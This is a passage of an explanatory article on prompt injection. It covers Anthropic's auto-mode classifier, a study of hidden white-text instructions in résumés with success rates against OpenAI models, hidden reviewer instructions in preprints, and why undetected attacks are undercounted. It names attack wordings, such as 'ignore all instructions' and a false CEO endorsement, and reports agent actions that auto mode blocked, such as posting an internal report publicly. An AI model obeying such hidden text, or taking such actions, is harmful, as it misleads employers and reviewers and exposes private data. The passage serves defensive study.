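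According to Crosley, Anthropic did not treat Rehberger's report as a flaw to fix, and replied that auto mode is a convenience with a best-effort classifier and that users should rely on isolating the agent and restricting its network access for security. The documentation also warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Both statements are consistent with the test results, but a reader who saw only the 0.00% in the August announcement could easily have got a different impression.

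### Hidden text in résumés

Real job seekers have hidden instructions in their CVs, as in the example David C used to explain prompt injection. Akdemir and Levy, in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (September 2025), describe cases they found on the job site Indeed, where they work. They print 13 examples, most of which tell an AI system to disregard its instructions and rate the candidate highly. In every case they identified, the job seeker had used very small white type, which a human recruiter would not see.

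They then tested how well such text works on a model that compares résumés with an employer's criteria. The model gives each criterion a score from 0 to 4, where 0 means that the résumé contains no evidence for it. In each experiment Akdemir and Levy added one of ten attack texts to the résumés in 50 pairs of jobs and applicants, which had 485 criteria between them. An attack counted as successful if it reduced the share of zeros by a statistically significant amount. They tried 24 combinations of prompt and response format on each of five OpenAI models, making 1,200 experiments in all:

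| Model | Average attack success | With the worst prompt | With the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.6% | 40% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.7% | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52.1% | 100% | 0% |

The averages include prompts with defences, so they understate the risk to an unprotected system. With no defence in the prompt, about half of the attacks got through across the five models, or roughly a third in some set-ups where the model was also asked to report any manipulation.

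The best prompt let through 4%. It put the résumé in a user message between tags marking it as untrusted, with warnings right before and after. The warnings told the model that this candidate was trying to manipulate it, whether or not that was true. To the researchers' surprise, the false accusation did no apparent harm with four of the models, although o4-mini sometimes refused to answer.

This is encouraging for simple defences, but the test was fairly easy because nobody revised the attacks to beat the best prompt. The measure also misses small effects. If the correction for multiple tests covered all 1,200 experiments, an attack that cut the share of zeros from 34% to 25% would have counted as a failure, even though it would have helped many candidates. Akdemir and Levy did not check whether the defences made the scores less accurate in other ways.

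The job seekers' wording may be less effective than what the researchers wrote. A plain command to ignore all instructions, the most common kind in the real résumés, succeeded in 17% of experiments, while a false story that the chief executive had already chosen the candidate succeeded in 47%.

Indeed's researchers chose to make the attacks ineffective instead of trying to catch and punish the applicants. They point out that some applicants may be desperate and others may have used a tool that inserted the text without asking. A payment firm would probably be less forgiving, but would have the same difficulty telling who wrote the text.

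### Hidden text in manuscripts

Researchers have tried the same trick on peer review. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were again in white text or tiny type.

An author at KAIST in South Korea called the practice inappropriate and said that a paper would be withdrawn. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended it as a way to expose reviewers who break the rules by leaving the work to AI. The organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, said that hiding such text to get a favourable review was misconduct.

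It is unclear from the count whether any of these instructions changed a decision. That depends on whether a reviewer gave the file to a model, and on which model. In the 2026 contests by Jain and colleagues, forged reviewer scores often led Gemini 2.5 Pro to accept a paper but almost never worked on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. But those were false claims of quality, and a hidden command might work better or worse.

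### Cases that nobody found

Seventeen preprints is a minimum, because the search may have missed others. If it caught half of the cases, the total would be about 34, and if it caught one in twenty, about 340. Nobody knows what share of manuscript cases it caught. For résumés, Akdemir and Levy do not say how many cases they found or how many résumés they searched.

Reported cases are probably not typical. White text and well-known phrases are easy to search for, but a false statement in ordinary black text, such as a claim that an earlier check has already verified the candidate's qualifications, looks like the rest of the document. A successful attack may also give nobody a reason to investigate.

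Company reports have the same gap. Anthropic describes three harmful actions that auto mode blocked inside the company, including an attempt to put an internal report on a public site. A block leaves a record, but an action the classifier wrongly approves looks like any other approved action unless somebody notices the damage. For example, a payment to a thief may go unnoticed until the real supplier complains.

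One way to estimate $c$ is to plant known cases, as the vendor did when it inserted a dangerous command into each tester's session. The job site Indeed could add hidden text to a sample of résumés and count how many its search finds, and the clerk's firm could send itself forged invoices. Either test would measure detection only for attacks like the planted ones.
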